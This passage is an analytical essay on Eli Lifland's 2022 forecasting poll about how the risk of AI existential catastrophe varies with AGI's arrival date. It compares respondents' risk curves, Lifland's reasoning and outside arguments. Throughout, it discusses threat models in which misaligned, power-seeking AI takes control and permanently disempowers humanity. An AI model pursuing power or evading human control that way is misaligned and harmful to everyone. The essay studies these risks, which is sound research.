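# Eli Lifland's 2022 forecasting thread on how AI risk depends on when AGI arrives

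## What the thread asked and what people answered

On 14 September 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland posted a short poll on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two discussion sites whose readers worry more than most people about the dangers of advanced AI. Many people on both sites had published guesses about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Many had also published guesses about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Lifland, posting as elifland (2022), asked in *Forecasting thread* how the likelihood of catastrophe depends on when AGI arrives. He asked how likely catastrophe is if AGI arrives before 2025, and how likely it is if AGI arrives after 2060.

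About 40 people answered each question. The median answer for an arrival before 2025 was 87%. For an arrival after 2060 it was 34%.

Readers of these sites call a person's beliefs about when AGI will arrive a "timeline", and a "short" one means soon. Lifland said he posted the question because earlier surveys had covered the chance of catastrophe or the arrival date, but none he knew of had covered how the risk varies with the date. He thought the answer mattered a great deal for understanding AI risk and choosing what to do about it. Someone who puts the risk at 95% if AGI arrives in 2027 and 20% if it arrives in 2070 has at least an initial reason to care a lot about delaying it for safety's sake, while someone who puts the risk at 50% whatever the date has little reason to.

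### What forecasters had asked before

Lifland had a strong record as a forecaster. He had started the forecasting group Samotsvety with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere, and on a members' page updated to 15 September 2022 Samotsvety (2022) listed him first of all time on INFER, a prediction platform that began as CSET-Foretell. On another platform, Good Judgment Open, his Brier score was 0.23 against a median of 0.301. (A Brier score measures the average squared gap between the probabilities someone gave and what then happened, so lower is better.)

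His record on AI was patchier, as Lifland acknowledged that summer in his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022*. He wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two tests of language models, MATH (competition math problems) and MMLU (exam questions across many subjects). Partly because of the miss on MATH, he moved his median date for transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) from around 2060 to around 2050. He added that this should raise his probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 "a bit", and guessed it would be between 20% and 60%.

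An earlier arrival of AGI might raise the risk of catastrophe before 2100 for two separate reasons. It leaves more years in which things can go wrong, and it might also make AGI itself more dangerous because people have had less time to prepare. The thread's questions isolate the second effect, since they set no deadline for the catastrophe.

Five days before the thread, Lifland had also published forecasts on behalf of Samotsvety (2022). Eleven of the group's forecasters gave a combined 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. (Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest.) Individual answers ranged from 4% to 98%, and the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining had a lower combined estimate of 23%. In the same post, the group put the chance of AGI within 20 years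 at 32%. The 38% estimate covers any arrival date up to 2070, so it doesn't distinguish the risk from an AGI built in 2023 from the risk from one built in 2069.

Surveys of outside experts separated risk and timing further. Katja Grace runs surveys of machine-learning researchers for AI Impacts, a research group. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported a median 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", and a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059. Lifland wanted to know whether the same person would become more pessimistic on learning that AGI was coming soon. Matching each researcher's date with their risk estimate would not have answered that either, because it would show only whether people who expect AGI soon are more pessimistic than people who don't.

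AI safety specialists had also answered surveys. The August 2020 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* went to 135 researchers and drew 75 replies. It was mainly meant to find out which kinds of catastrophe they thought most likely. *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), a list compiled by AI Impacts, includes another survey, which drew 44 replies from about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents estimated how likely the future is to be drastically worse than it could have been, either because of too little technical safety research or because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The questions did not specify when AGI would arrive.

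LessWrong readers came closer, more or less by accident, in September 2020, when several of them posted probability distributions for the date of an existential catastrophe. Some built theirs by multiplying their AGI timeline by a chance that AGI goes badly. One person used a flat 50%. Another also averaged about 50% but lowered the number over time, to allow for a growing chance that people would know what they were doing. Those falling probabilities already form a risk curve, since they give one person's chance of catastrophe for each possible arrival date.

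Two months later, the LessWrong poll *AGI Predictions* included questions about the chance of catastrophe in two economic scenarios. In one, world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in a single year. In the other, the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. The scenarios differ in how abruptly AI changes the economy, not in when it does, so a slow transition could start in 2026 and a sudden one in 2060.

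### Five questions and a clickable scale

Lifland divided the possible arrival dates for AGI into five windows: before 2025, 2025–2030, 2030–2040, 2040–2060, and after 2060. For each, he asked how likely catastrophe would be if AGI arrived then. Respondents could answer even for windows they considered unlikely. Lifland himself gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving before 2025, but estimated a 65% chance of catastrophe if it did.

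The poll did not collect the chance of each window, though, and without it the votes cannot yield anyone's overall risk. That takes both halves:

overall risk = the sum, over the five windows, of P(catastrophe | AGI arrives in the window) × P(AGI arrives in the window)

Two people with identical votes can therefore hold very different views of the overall risk. If both answered 95% for the early windows and 20% for the last, the one who expects AGI in 2028 would put the overall risk near 95%, while the one who expects it in 2080 would put it near 20%.

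Respondents voted by clicking on a scale from 1% to 99%. The format came from Ought, a research organisation where Lifland had worked on using AI to support reasoning. Ought's *Embedded Interactive Predictions on LessWrong* explained that readers could hover over the scale to see others' predictions, click to add their own, and click again to delete it. Names appear beside the votes. One reader of *AGI Predictions*, which used the same format, asked whether it would be better to hide other people's votes until after voting, since seeing them could sway people a lot. For the same reason, forty answers in this thread from people who could see one another's votes are less informative than forty independent ones, though by an unknown amount.

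A bigger problem is that Lifland's post defined neither AGI nor existential catastrophe. Three days in, a reader named Roddy MacSween asked what definition of AGI he was using, and the question has no reply. Respondents had at least two definitions to choose from. The 2020 LessWrong poll had defined AGI as a single system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Samotsvety used a definition from the FTX Foundation, a funder, which required AI to transform the world as profoundly as cheap AI able to replace all human labour would. A system could meet the first definition years before anything met the second. Voters may therefore have understood "AGI arrives in 2029" differently, and that alone could explain some of the disagreement in the results.

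### The results

Counting the votes gives the following.

| AGI arrives | Answers | Lowest and highest | Median | Lifland's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 40 | 3–99% | 87% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 42 | 3–99% | 74.5% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 43 | 3–96% | 65% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 41 | 2–87% | 46% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 42 | 2–63% | 34% | 45% |

The median falls with each later arrival window, and the largest drop, 19 points, is between the 2030s and the two decades after. Six accounts chose 99%, the highest the scale allows, for an AGI before 2025, while nobody went above 63% for one after 2060. Answers of 50% or more fell from 35 of 40 for the earliest window to 9 of 42 for the latest.

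These counts include some double voting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later wrote the AI 2027 scenario with Lifland and others, commented under the thread that he had accidentally voted twice because he had not realised the LessWrong and EA Forum versions shared one poll. The names "Sharmake" and "Sharmake Farah" also look like one person with an account on each site. Removing one set of votes for each of the two changes no median by more than about three points.

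Kokotajlo's duplicate sets of answers match exactly. The two Sharmake accounts both give 99% for the two early windows, but they differ on the 2030s (82% and 75%) and on after 2060 (40% and 21%). If one person answered twice, their estimates for the later windows are rough, and there is no reason to think other people's are more precise.

Different people skipped different questions, which could by itself make the median fall. Katja Grace, Joel Becker and a user called weeatquince gave low answers for every window except the first, which they skipped, and their absence raises the first median. But the medians also fall among the 31 people who seem to have answered all five questions, from 85% to 75%, 63%, 46% and about 34%, so the decline reflects people's own estimates and not just differences in who answered.

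Thirty of those 31 people gave a lower risk if AGI arrives after 2060 than if it arrives before 2025, and 27 never raised their answer from one window to the next. The typical drop from the first window to the last was 49 points.

What these people did not share was a level. Here are a few of the curves, all in per cent:

| | Before 2025 | 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
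| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95 | 90 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 73 | 53 | 41 | 30 | 28 |
| Katja Grace | – | 12 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Quintin Pope | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| sbowman | 25 | 18 | 15 | 35 | 45 |
| Matthew van der Merwe | 28 | 36 | – | – | 63 |

Greenblatt and Pope both work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, yet their answers to the first question differ by 66 points. That is more than the typical respondent's estimate drops from the first window to the last. On this evidence, the arrival date matters to nearly everyone who answered, but who is answering predicts the estimate better than the date does.

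Whether Pope's curve counts as flat depends on the measure. It barely moves in percentage points, but it drops by over 40% as a proportion, close to Kokotajlo's drop of a bit under half. The two differ much more in odds. Kokotajlo goes from 19 to 1 in favour of catastrophe to evens, while Pope goes from about 13 to 1 against to 24 to 1 against. There is no neutral way to say who thinks the date matters more, and estimates that start near zero can't fall by many percentage points.

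Of the 31, only sbowman gave a higher risk for the last window than for the first, with answers that fall until the 2030s and then rise. Van der Merwe is not among the 31 because he skipped two windows, but his three answers rise with each later window. Neither left an explanation in the thread. Lifland wrote out his reasoning and Kokotajlo commented on his own late-window numbers, but nearly everyone else gave only percentages.

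### Whose opinions these were

Respondents were self-selected from two sites that many people visit because they are concerned about AI catastrophe. The machine-learning researchers in Grace's survey gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, and the thread's lowest median, for the most distant window, is nearly seven times that. The questions differ (Grace's did not ask people to assume that AGI arrives at a particular time), but wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The levels of risk in the first table are best read as the views of a few dozen people, most of whom thought the danger was high before being asked about dates.

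The direction of the curve is better supported, because less pessimistic respondents also gave lower risks for later arrival dates. Conor Sullivan's estimates fell in steps from 20% to 5%. Grace's own answers are in the same range as those of the researchers she surveys, and they fall by two thirds. Even the user "nil", who never went above 3%, ended at 2%. But the sample has few optimists, and people who think the question is confused probably didn't open the thread. Metaculus (2022), in *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...*, put the same question to another forecasting community from 8 October.

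Some votes may also date from after 2022, because the poll stayed open and its list shows names and percentages without dates. LessWrong does store a creation date for each prediction, as one of the site's developers explained in a comment on the *2025 prediction thread*, so someone could check by querying the site. Until then, it is safer to treat the medians as combining votes cast over an unknown period. The timing matters most for the early windows, because someone voting in late 2023 would have seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had not been released in September 2022.

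There is no such doubt about Lifland's own answers, since he wrote them out under the post within minutes. They fell by only 20 points across the five windows, starting 22 points below the median and ending 11 above it. Among the 31 people who answered everything, only Pope, Sullivan, "nil" and Benjamin Rachbach came down by less.

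## Lifland's view: the date matters, but not overwhelmingly

Lifland labelled the reasoning behind his answers "exploratory". He put the overall risk at about 50%, and then split the other 50% into three ways things could go well:

- **Easy alignment (10%).** Alignment turns out not to be very hard, and common-sense safety efforts are enough.
- **Hard technical work (20%).** Researchers solve alignment without much help from governments or agreements between developers, though probably with a lot of help from weaker AIs in aligning stronger ones.
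- **Coordinated slowdown (20%).** The technical work is just as hard, but developers slow down. They spend a long time with systems that are useful to study and can help with alignment, but can't yet cause an existential catastrophe.

### What extra time would buy

If alignment is easy, developers should manage it about as well in 2028 as in 2058, though Lifland thought a short timeline might hurt a little.

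He guessed that the date matters most for hard technical work. Extra years would give researchers more time and let the AI safety field recruit and train more of them. But he also noted that, under certain assumptions, a later AGI could leave less time with strong systems. He didn't say which assumptions, but one possibility is that AI stays weak until the 2050s and a breakthrough then takes it to AGI within a year. Researchers would then have only that year to experiment on anything like the system they had to align, even after thirty years of thinking about the problem.

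How bad that would be depends on what kind of research alignment needs, which Lifland discussed in an interview with Ozzie Gooen after ChatGPT came out. Some researchers think alignment requires a fundamentally better understanding of how AI systems work, while others think careful trial and error on real systems will mostly be enough. Lifland was in between. He saw a good chance that alignment would need a conceptual insight at some point, but he believed experiments might lead to it. On that view, thirty years of research without strong systems to test would be worth something, but much less than thirty years with them.

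Researchers also disagree about how much weaker AIs can help with alignment. Two weeks before the thread, in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), his review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book, Lifland called this help his biggest current hope for alignment and said he wasn't sure how far it would go. He told Gooen that the question was one of the biggest disagreements in the field. Some researchers treat using AI as an ordinary part of alignment research, and think people are more or less doomed if it doesn't work. The pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that asking one AI to align another is about the most dangerous thing anyone could do with it. Lifland described the crux as whether an AI can be useful enough for this work without being dangerous. If it can, researchers need a long gap between the first AIs that can help and the first that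 can take over, which a late arrival date doesn't guarantee.

Field-building has a similar complication. Lifland told Gooen that the coming year would be important for it because ChatGPT had made more people take AI seriously. (He guessed that existing training programmes took about 200 people in total, and would have liked them to take 500.) If people join the field because they see AI progressing, extra decades without much progress would add fewer researchers than one might expect.

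Lifland wasn't sure whether a later AGI would make a coordinated slowdown easier or harder. By then the leading developers might not be worried about alignment at all, which would make an agreement harder to reach. According to *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, an essay from the research group Forethought, if AI takes over AI research only by the end of 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders, and there is a substantial possibility that China will be ahead.

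On the other hand, Lifland expected a later AGI to come with more warning shots, meaning visible, limited AI failures that lead people to take the danger more seriously. On balance, he guessed that extra time helps slightly. His book review gives a reason to doubt even that, quoting Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage but unable to kill everyone, so a warning shot of that size is unlikely. He was also more doubtful than some that people would do better after one. Lifland listed this among the points that resonated with him most, though he kept some hope for a huge warning shot.

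Daniel Filan (2026) asked Lifland about the AI 2027 scenario in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Lifland said his team had tried for a while to write a good ending in which solving alignment took more than a two- or three-month pause, but struggled to write anything that seemed realistic because the necessary geopolitical assumptions were too hard to make. This difficulty is consistent with the idea that an early AGI leaves little room for coordination, but it doesn't show that a later one leaves more. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, now recommends a long slowdown anyway. In its *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

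### From reasons to a total

Lifland then turned these intuitions "very roughly" into a risk for each arrival window. Weighted by the chance he gave each window, these add up to his overall risk:

65%×1% + 60%×8% + 55%×28% + 50%×25% + 45%×38% = 50.45%

The table shows how much each window adds, and what happens if the group's median answers replace his while his timeline stays the same.

| AGI arrives | Lifland's chance of this window | Lifland's risk | Adds (points) | Group's median risk | Adds (points) |
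|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 | 87% | 0.87 |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80 | 74.5% | 5.96 |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40 | 65% | 18.20 |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50 | 46% | 11.50 |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10 | 34% | 12.92 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **50.45** | | **49.45** |

Lifland pointed out that his total agreed with his original guess of about 50%. That is a fair check on the average of his five answers, but not on the slope. A flat 50% for every window would have passed, and the group's much steeper curve comes within a point of it. The group was more pessimistic than Lifland about every window before 2040 and more optimistic about both windows after it. Since he gave a 63% chance of arrival after 2040, the differences nearly cancel.

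The differences between the two curves stop cancelling out when the timeline changes. For illustration, an invented timeline might give AGI no chance of arriving before 2025, a 50% chance in 2025–2030, 30% in the 2030s, 12% in 2040–2060 and 8% later. Lifland's risk curve then gives an overall risk of about 56%, and the group's gives about 65%. Switching to this shorter timeline raises the overall risk by about 6 points with Lifland's curve and by more than 15 with the group's, but wouldn't change it with a flat curve.

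So two people could agree on a 50% risk for years and then disagree sharply when AGI starts to look close. That prospect is no longer remote for Lifland. His 2022 timeline had its midpoint around 2050, but by the time he spoke to Filan, his median for AGI was about 2035.

The total also depends on AGI arriving eventually, an assumption he didn't mention. His five chances add up to 100%, which leaves no chance that it never arrives. In his review of MacAskill, he had given transformative AI an 80% chance by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe. If that carries over to AGI, about 20 of the 38 points in his last window cover AGI arriving after 2100 or never. If AGI never came in any of those cases, the overall risk would fall by 9 points, to about 41%. The forecasters at Samotsvety gave a lower combined chance of AGI by 2100, 73%, which leaves a higher chance that it arrives later or never.

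### Do the reasons support the numbers?

Lifland thought extra time probably helps with hard technical work, helps slightly with coordination, and does little harm anywhere, so his estimate of the risk should fall the later AGI arrives. He never said how likely each way of succeeding would be in each window, so the even five-point steps are his judgement and don't follow from the 10%, 20% and 20%.

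Lifland's estimated chance of success rises from 35% for an AGI before 2025 to 55% for one after 2060. Suppose easy alignment contributes 10 points throughout, since he thought the date hardly mattered there. The combined contribution of hard technical work and a coordinated slowdown must then grow from 25 points to 45. If the slowdown stays at 20 points, technical work rises from 5 points to 25. If the two share the growth equally, technical work could rise from 15 points to 25 and the slowdown from 10 to 20, which is a large increase given that he called the effect of a later date on the slowdown slightly positive. Lifland concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount". That describes his totals well enough, but at least one of the routes to success must depend quite heavily on the date.

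The steps are also less even than they look, because the windows have different lengths. Lifland's risk estimate falls by five points from the 2025–2030 window to the 2030s, and by another five from the 2030s to the 2040–2060 window. The first drop spans seven and a half years, measured between the middles of the windows, and the second spans fifteen. Taken literally, an extra year lowers the risk about twice as much around 2030 as around 2040. That could be right if the first few years of preparation do the most good, but he may just have been choosing round numbers.

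His earlier and more detailed estimate doesn't help with the slope. In the book review he used six steps from a report by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, each conditional on the ones before:

1. By 2100, developers can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at tasks important for gaining power (80%).
2. They have strong incentives to build and deploy it (85%).
3. Making it safe is much harder than making something that is merely attractive to deploy (75%).
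4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage (90%).
5. Humanity permanently loses power to them (80%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 35%. Leaving out the first step gives about 44%, the risk if such AI is possible by 2100. Only the first step contains a date, so the calculation gives the same 44% whether the AI arrives in 2030 or 2090. To show how the risk depends on the arrival date, Lifland would have had to say how the probabilities of the later steps change with time, most obviously the third (which more research might lower) and the fifth (where he placed his hope for a huge warning shot).

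The 44% is slightly below the lowest of his five answers in the thread, partly because the review counted only takeovers by misaligned AI. The thread asked about any existential catastrophe caused by AI, including through deliberate misuse. In a footnote to the Samotsvety forecasts, Lifland called that difference "non-negligible" for him. He also wrote in the review that further thought could move his 35% to anywhere from 10% to 90%, a range four times as wide as the drop across his risk curve.

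Four years later he still had no good way to fill the gap, and told Filan that he was "generally confused" about the chance of alignment going well. He had worked on a very simple model in which that chance depends on two things: how much computing power developers devote to alignment, compared with what going full speed on capabilities would take, and how good their leaders' decisions are. The model lacked a sound way to estimate how likely a particular AI is to be misaligned and how much each safety measure changes that. The arrival date isn't one of the model's inputs, so extra years would lower the risk only if they led developers to do more alignment work or make better decisions.

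Lifland told Gooen in 2022 that the final number in this kind of forecast is often not worth much, and that most of the value is in the arguments other people can build on.

All three of Lifland's ways of succeeding involve solving alignment, so a reader on the EA Forum asked whether he thought a misaligned AGI would necessarily cause an existential catastrophe. Lifland replied that he hadn't meant that. He thought people very likely need to solve alignment at some point, because they need powerful aligned AIs to achieve humanity's potential. But he wasn't confident that the first misaligned AGI would be enough to cause a catastrophe, especially under a weak definition of AGI.

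His reply affects how to read the poll. Suppose a fairly weak, misaligned AGI arrives in 2029 and people survive it. They might have another decade to solve alignment before a much stronger system appears. If they fail, a catastrophe in 2040 would still count towards the risk given AGI in 2025–2030. Someone who uses "AGI" only for the much stronger system wouldn't expect that extra decade after AGI arrives. Part of the gap between Lifland's 60% for 2025–2030 and the group's 74.5% may therefore come from different assumptions about how much time would be left after AGI.

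## Steeper, flatter and rising risk curves, and what divides them

Most respondents expected the risk to fall faster than Lifland did. A few gave such low initial estimates that the risk had little room to fall, and two gave curves that ended higher than they began. Almost nobody explained their curve, so the best arguments for each shape come from outside the thread, some of them from the same people.

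### A point a year

The clearest case for a steep curve is McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), published two weeks before the thread opened. McAleese asked whether people should prefer superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) to arrive sooner or later.

McAleese began by estimating the risk if superintelligence arrived immediately. That risk might be 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment work. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk from AI this century at about 10%, assuming a serious effort to reduce it. Researchers had begun alignment work by 2022, so McAleese chose 50% and called the estimate very uncertain.

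McAleese next guessed how fast the risk falls. Researchers tend to solve the easy problems first, which should slow progress. But the number of researchers was growing, and their work should become more relevant as superintelligence gets closer and they can be surer which techniques its builders will use. McAleese guessed that these effects roughly cancel, with each year of alignment research lowering the risk by about one percentage point and the problem more or less solved after 50 years.

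The estimate's weakest part is its assumption that risk falls in a straight line. A reviewer doubted that cutting the risk from 50% to 49% would take about as long as cutting it from 2% to 1%, and McAleese conceded that the estimate might give too little weight to diminishing returns.

The slope is still close to the thread's. The table compares the middle of the 2030–2040 window with the middle of the 2040–2060 window.

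| | Risk in 2035 | Risk in 2050 | Fall per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread medians | 65% | 46% | 1.3 |
| McAleese | 37% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Lifland | 55% | 50% | 0.3 |

The levels of risk differ much more than the slopes. McAleese's line reaches zero around 2072, while the thread's median for an AGI after 2060 was still 34%. The typical respondent seems to have expected about the same reduction in risk per year of delay as McAleese, but did not expect fifty years of delay to eliminate the risk.

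If superintelligence arrives later, people are also exposed for longer to other threats to humanity's future, which an aligned superintelligence might have protected them from. McAleese used a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A **state risk**, such as a large asteroid strike, comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, so it builds up year by year. A **step risk** comes from going through a particular change, and people face it once, during the change or just after it. Building the first superintelligence is a step risk, so waiting doesn't add to it and may reduce it if people use the time well.

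Ord's estimates make the state risks look small. Per century, he gave about 1 in 10,000 for all natural disasters, 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Together they come to roughly 0.003% a year, about 300 times less than the one percentage point a year by which McAleese expected alignment research to reduce the risk from AI. McAleese thought that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could put off superintelligence for a thousand years.

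Other new technologies are a stronger reason to hurry. Ord gave 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics this century, and 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 for two broader groups of human-made dangers, which combine to about 8%. An aligned superintelligence might protect people from these dangers if it came first. McAleese noted that 8% is close to Ord's 10% for AI, but the decision to wait one more year depends on the yearly risks. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, so waiting is still clearly better unless alignment research has nearly stalled or one of the other technologies is about to arrive.

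Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already shown that waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly proportional gain in safety exceeds the yearly risk from everything else. On McAleese's numbers, the first year of waiting raises the chance of a safe outcome from 50% to 51%, a proportional gain of 2%.

These other dangers matter for deciding when to build superintelligence, but they don't belong in the thread's risk curves, because Lifland asked only about catastrophes that AI causes.

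### Why some people start low

Quintin Pope's answers fell from 7% to 4%, and Katja Grace's from 12% to 4%. Neither explained their votes in the thread. Both published reasons for thinking AI is less dangerous than many of their peers believe. Those reasons fit the votes, but it is a guess that the votes were based on them.

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, put the chance of doom at around 5%. Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, had argued in a podcast interview that AI was almost certain to end humanity, and that today's training methods can't reliably give an AI the aims its makers want. One of his main examples is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who want other things, such as ice cream.

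Pope thinks we can learn roughly nothing about AI from the comparison. Evolution could shape how people learn and what they find rewarding, but it couldn't directly adjust what they came to want. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't want it. Training adjusts an AI's thinking directly, and an AI that has learned from human writing will presumably have a concept of human values. Pope also expects existing alignment methods to keep working as AI becomes more capable, with some ordinary engineering.

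If Pope is right, there is little danger for extra decades of research to remove. But his argument depends on developers building AGI much as they build AI now. An AGI that arrived after 2060 would be more likely to come from some other approach, which ought to make Pope less confident. Yet he gave his lowest risk estimates for the two latest windows, so something other than this argument must have lowered them.

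*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), published two weeks before the thread, questioned all three parts of the usual argument for AI risk: that superhuman AI will pursue goals, that the goals will be bad for people, and that the AI will be able to take control. An AI could run someone's social media or tidy their house without relentlessly pursuing a goal. AI has learned to draw human faces without missing important features, so it might learn human values closely enough too. And taking over the world is difficult and would take a lot of resources, which makes it a poor way of achieving most goals. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

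That October, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered Grace point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argued that AI's values could differ from people's by more than is commonly acknowledged.

One of Grace's holes does involve time. If advanced AI at first does only a tiny share of the world's thinking, and its share takes decades to grow to a majority, people will get a lot of practice at stopping AI power grabs. But that depends on how gradually AI spreads once it is advanced, and it could spread slowly after arriving in 2030 or quickly after arriving in 2060.

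Her numbers are low, but the eight-point drop cut her estimate by two-thirds, so they don't mean she thinks the date is unimportant. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published three months after the thread, argued that even a couple of extra years could be worth a huge effort. One year gives the world eight billion more person-years, and people need to use only a small fraction of them well. Relations between countries might also improve in that time, and public opinion can turn quickly, as it did in February 2020.

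### How waiting could make things worse

A rising curve would make sense if delay can raise the risk. Many people who have argued this worry about a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power built up before AGI is possible. That stock would let AGI spread or improve abruptly once it became possible.

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, estimates how much faster hardware could make AI systems during a pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the graphics-chip computing power that a dollar could buy doubled every two and a half years. If governments paused AI development but not chip development, the same pace would make AI systems 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Developers could use all of that extra speed as soon as the pause ended. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps of this kind. When AI improves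 in small steps, developers can use well-tested systems to help align slightly stronger ones and have time to notice mistakes, but a big jump removes both safeguards.

McAleese worried more about who would build a superintelligence. As hardware gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to build one, including small ones with no safety team. It would be harder for them to reach an agreement and for inspectors to keep track of them. Yudkowsky, in a passage Grace quotes, expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can. In the worst case McAleese considered, anyone could build a superintelligence on a home computer. AI would then become a state risk, because the danger would last as long as people had computers.

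The leaders might also be less careful. Grace reports an argument from the blogger Scott Alexander that a campaign to slow AI down would mostly affect the United States and the friendliest, most cautious companies, so reckless ones would reach AGI first. Belrose similarly expected a pause in Western countries to lead the least safety-conscious researchers to work for labs elsewhere.

Grace doubted that developers are forced to race. In one of her simple games, two players each choose whether to build AI. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose ten units instead. When the other player holds back, holding back is worth 0 and building is worth −1. When the other player builds, holding back is worth −10 and building is worth −6. So each player does best by copying the other, and two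 players who trust each other can both hold back. If the chance of disaster is low enough, the game becomes an ordinary arms race, and if it is high enough, nobody should ever build. Grace found some of the arguments for speed plausible, but she thought they could also turn out to favor slowing down.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the overhang argument "pretty bad" in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think racing ahead would be suicidal because researchers are too far from solving alignment. For someone who already puts the risk from an early AGI near 100%, an overhang can't make a later one much riskier.

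The size of the overhang also depends on what the pause covers. Belrose assumed that chips would keep improving as fast as before, even while some of the chipmakers' best customers couldn't train larger models. A pause that also covered chip development would leave a smaller overhang, but Belrose thought governments were unlikely to agree to one because graphics chips have so many other uses.

Most of these arguments concern an AGI that somebody held back. They apply much less to one that arrives in 2065 because it was hard to build. (An overhang could still form in that case, if what developers lacked for forty years was an idea and not chips.)

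### What a late arrival would tell us

Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem in a comment under the thread, and it matters more for interpreting the results than anything else posted there. His answers for the two latest windows, both 50%, were higher than he expected. He had often said that if Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, two researchers with longer timelines than his, were right about when AGI would arrive, "we're probably OK". He still thought so, and wrote that his overall risk would be below 50% with Cotra's timeline.

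But AGI arriving in 2042 would not show that Cotra had been right about AI, because AGI might have been within reach much earlier and been delayed by something strange. Kokotajlo's example was a scary AI accident in 2025, after which governments ban AI for 15 years until North Korea builds it. He thought this world would be more dangerous than the one Cotra expected, because AI would be cheaper to make, the overhang would be larger and progress would be faster once it resumed. He was very unsure of his estimates for late AGI, but fairly confident that early AGI would be very dangerous.

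In his comment, he distinguishes two questions that the poll combines: how much risk there is in worlds where AGI comes late, and how much delaying AGI would lower the risk in our world. A made-up example shows how much the answers can differ.

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI is fairly easy to build and a 20% chance that it is hard. If it is hard, it arrives in 2042, with a 30% risk of catastrophe. If it is easy, it normally arrives in 2028, with an 80% risk. But in one in ten of the easy cases, an accident leads to a ban that holds until 2042, and the risk is then 70%.

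That gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2042 because it was hard and an 8% chance of arriving then because of a ban. The risk given arrival in 2042 is the average of the two cases, weighted by their chances:

(20 × 30% + 8 × 70%) ÷ 28 ≈ 41%

This person's risk curve therefore falls 39 points, from 80% for 2028 to 41% for 2042. A ban changes the date only in a world where AGI is easy to build, and there it lowers the risk by just 10 points. The rest of the fall comes from learning that AGI was probably hard to build.

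The next table changes only the risk after a ban.

| Risk after a ban | Risk given arrival in 2042 | Fall in the risk curve | What the ban does to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 41% | 39 points | Lowers it by 10 points |
| 85% | 46% | 34 points | Raises it by 5 points |
| 20% | 27% | 53 points | Lowers it by 60 points |

In the second row, the curve falls steeply even though the ban makes things worse. In the third, people use the extra years well, and the ban helps even more than the curve suggests. Readers can't tell from a falling curve alone which of these the forecaster believes.

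The example also shows how people's timelines can affect their votes. A second person might agree about the risk in every kind of world but think there is a 95% chance that AGI is easy. Most of their 2042 cases would then involve a ban, and their answer for 2042 would be 56% instead of 41%. Some of the thread's disagreement about the risk from late arrivals may therefore come from disagreement about how soon AGI is possible. The poll didn't ask for timelines, so its results don't show how much.

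It also makes the match between McAleese's slope and the slope in the thread less impressive, because the two could be equal by coincidence. McAleese estimated the effect of an extra year of alignment research, while the respondents estimated the risk given a date, which includes whatever they would infer about the world from that date.

Lifland's reasoning includes both effects of delaying AGI and features of worlds where AGI arrives late. A delay could provide more time for technical work. But when he said that a later AGI was "probably associated with" more warning shots, he was describing those worlds, and delaying AGI might or might not produce the warnings.

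### What people actually disagree about

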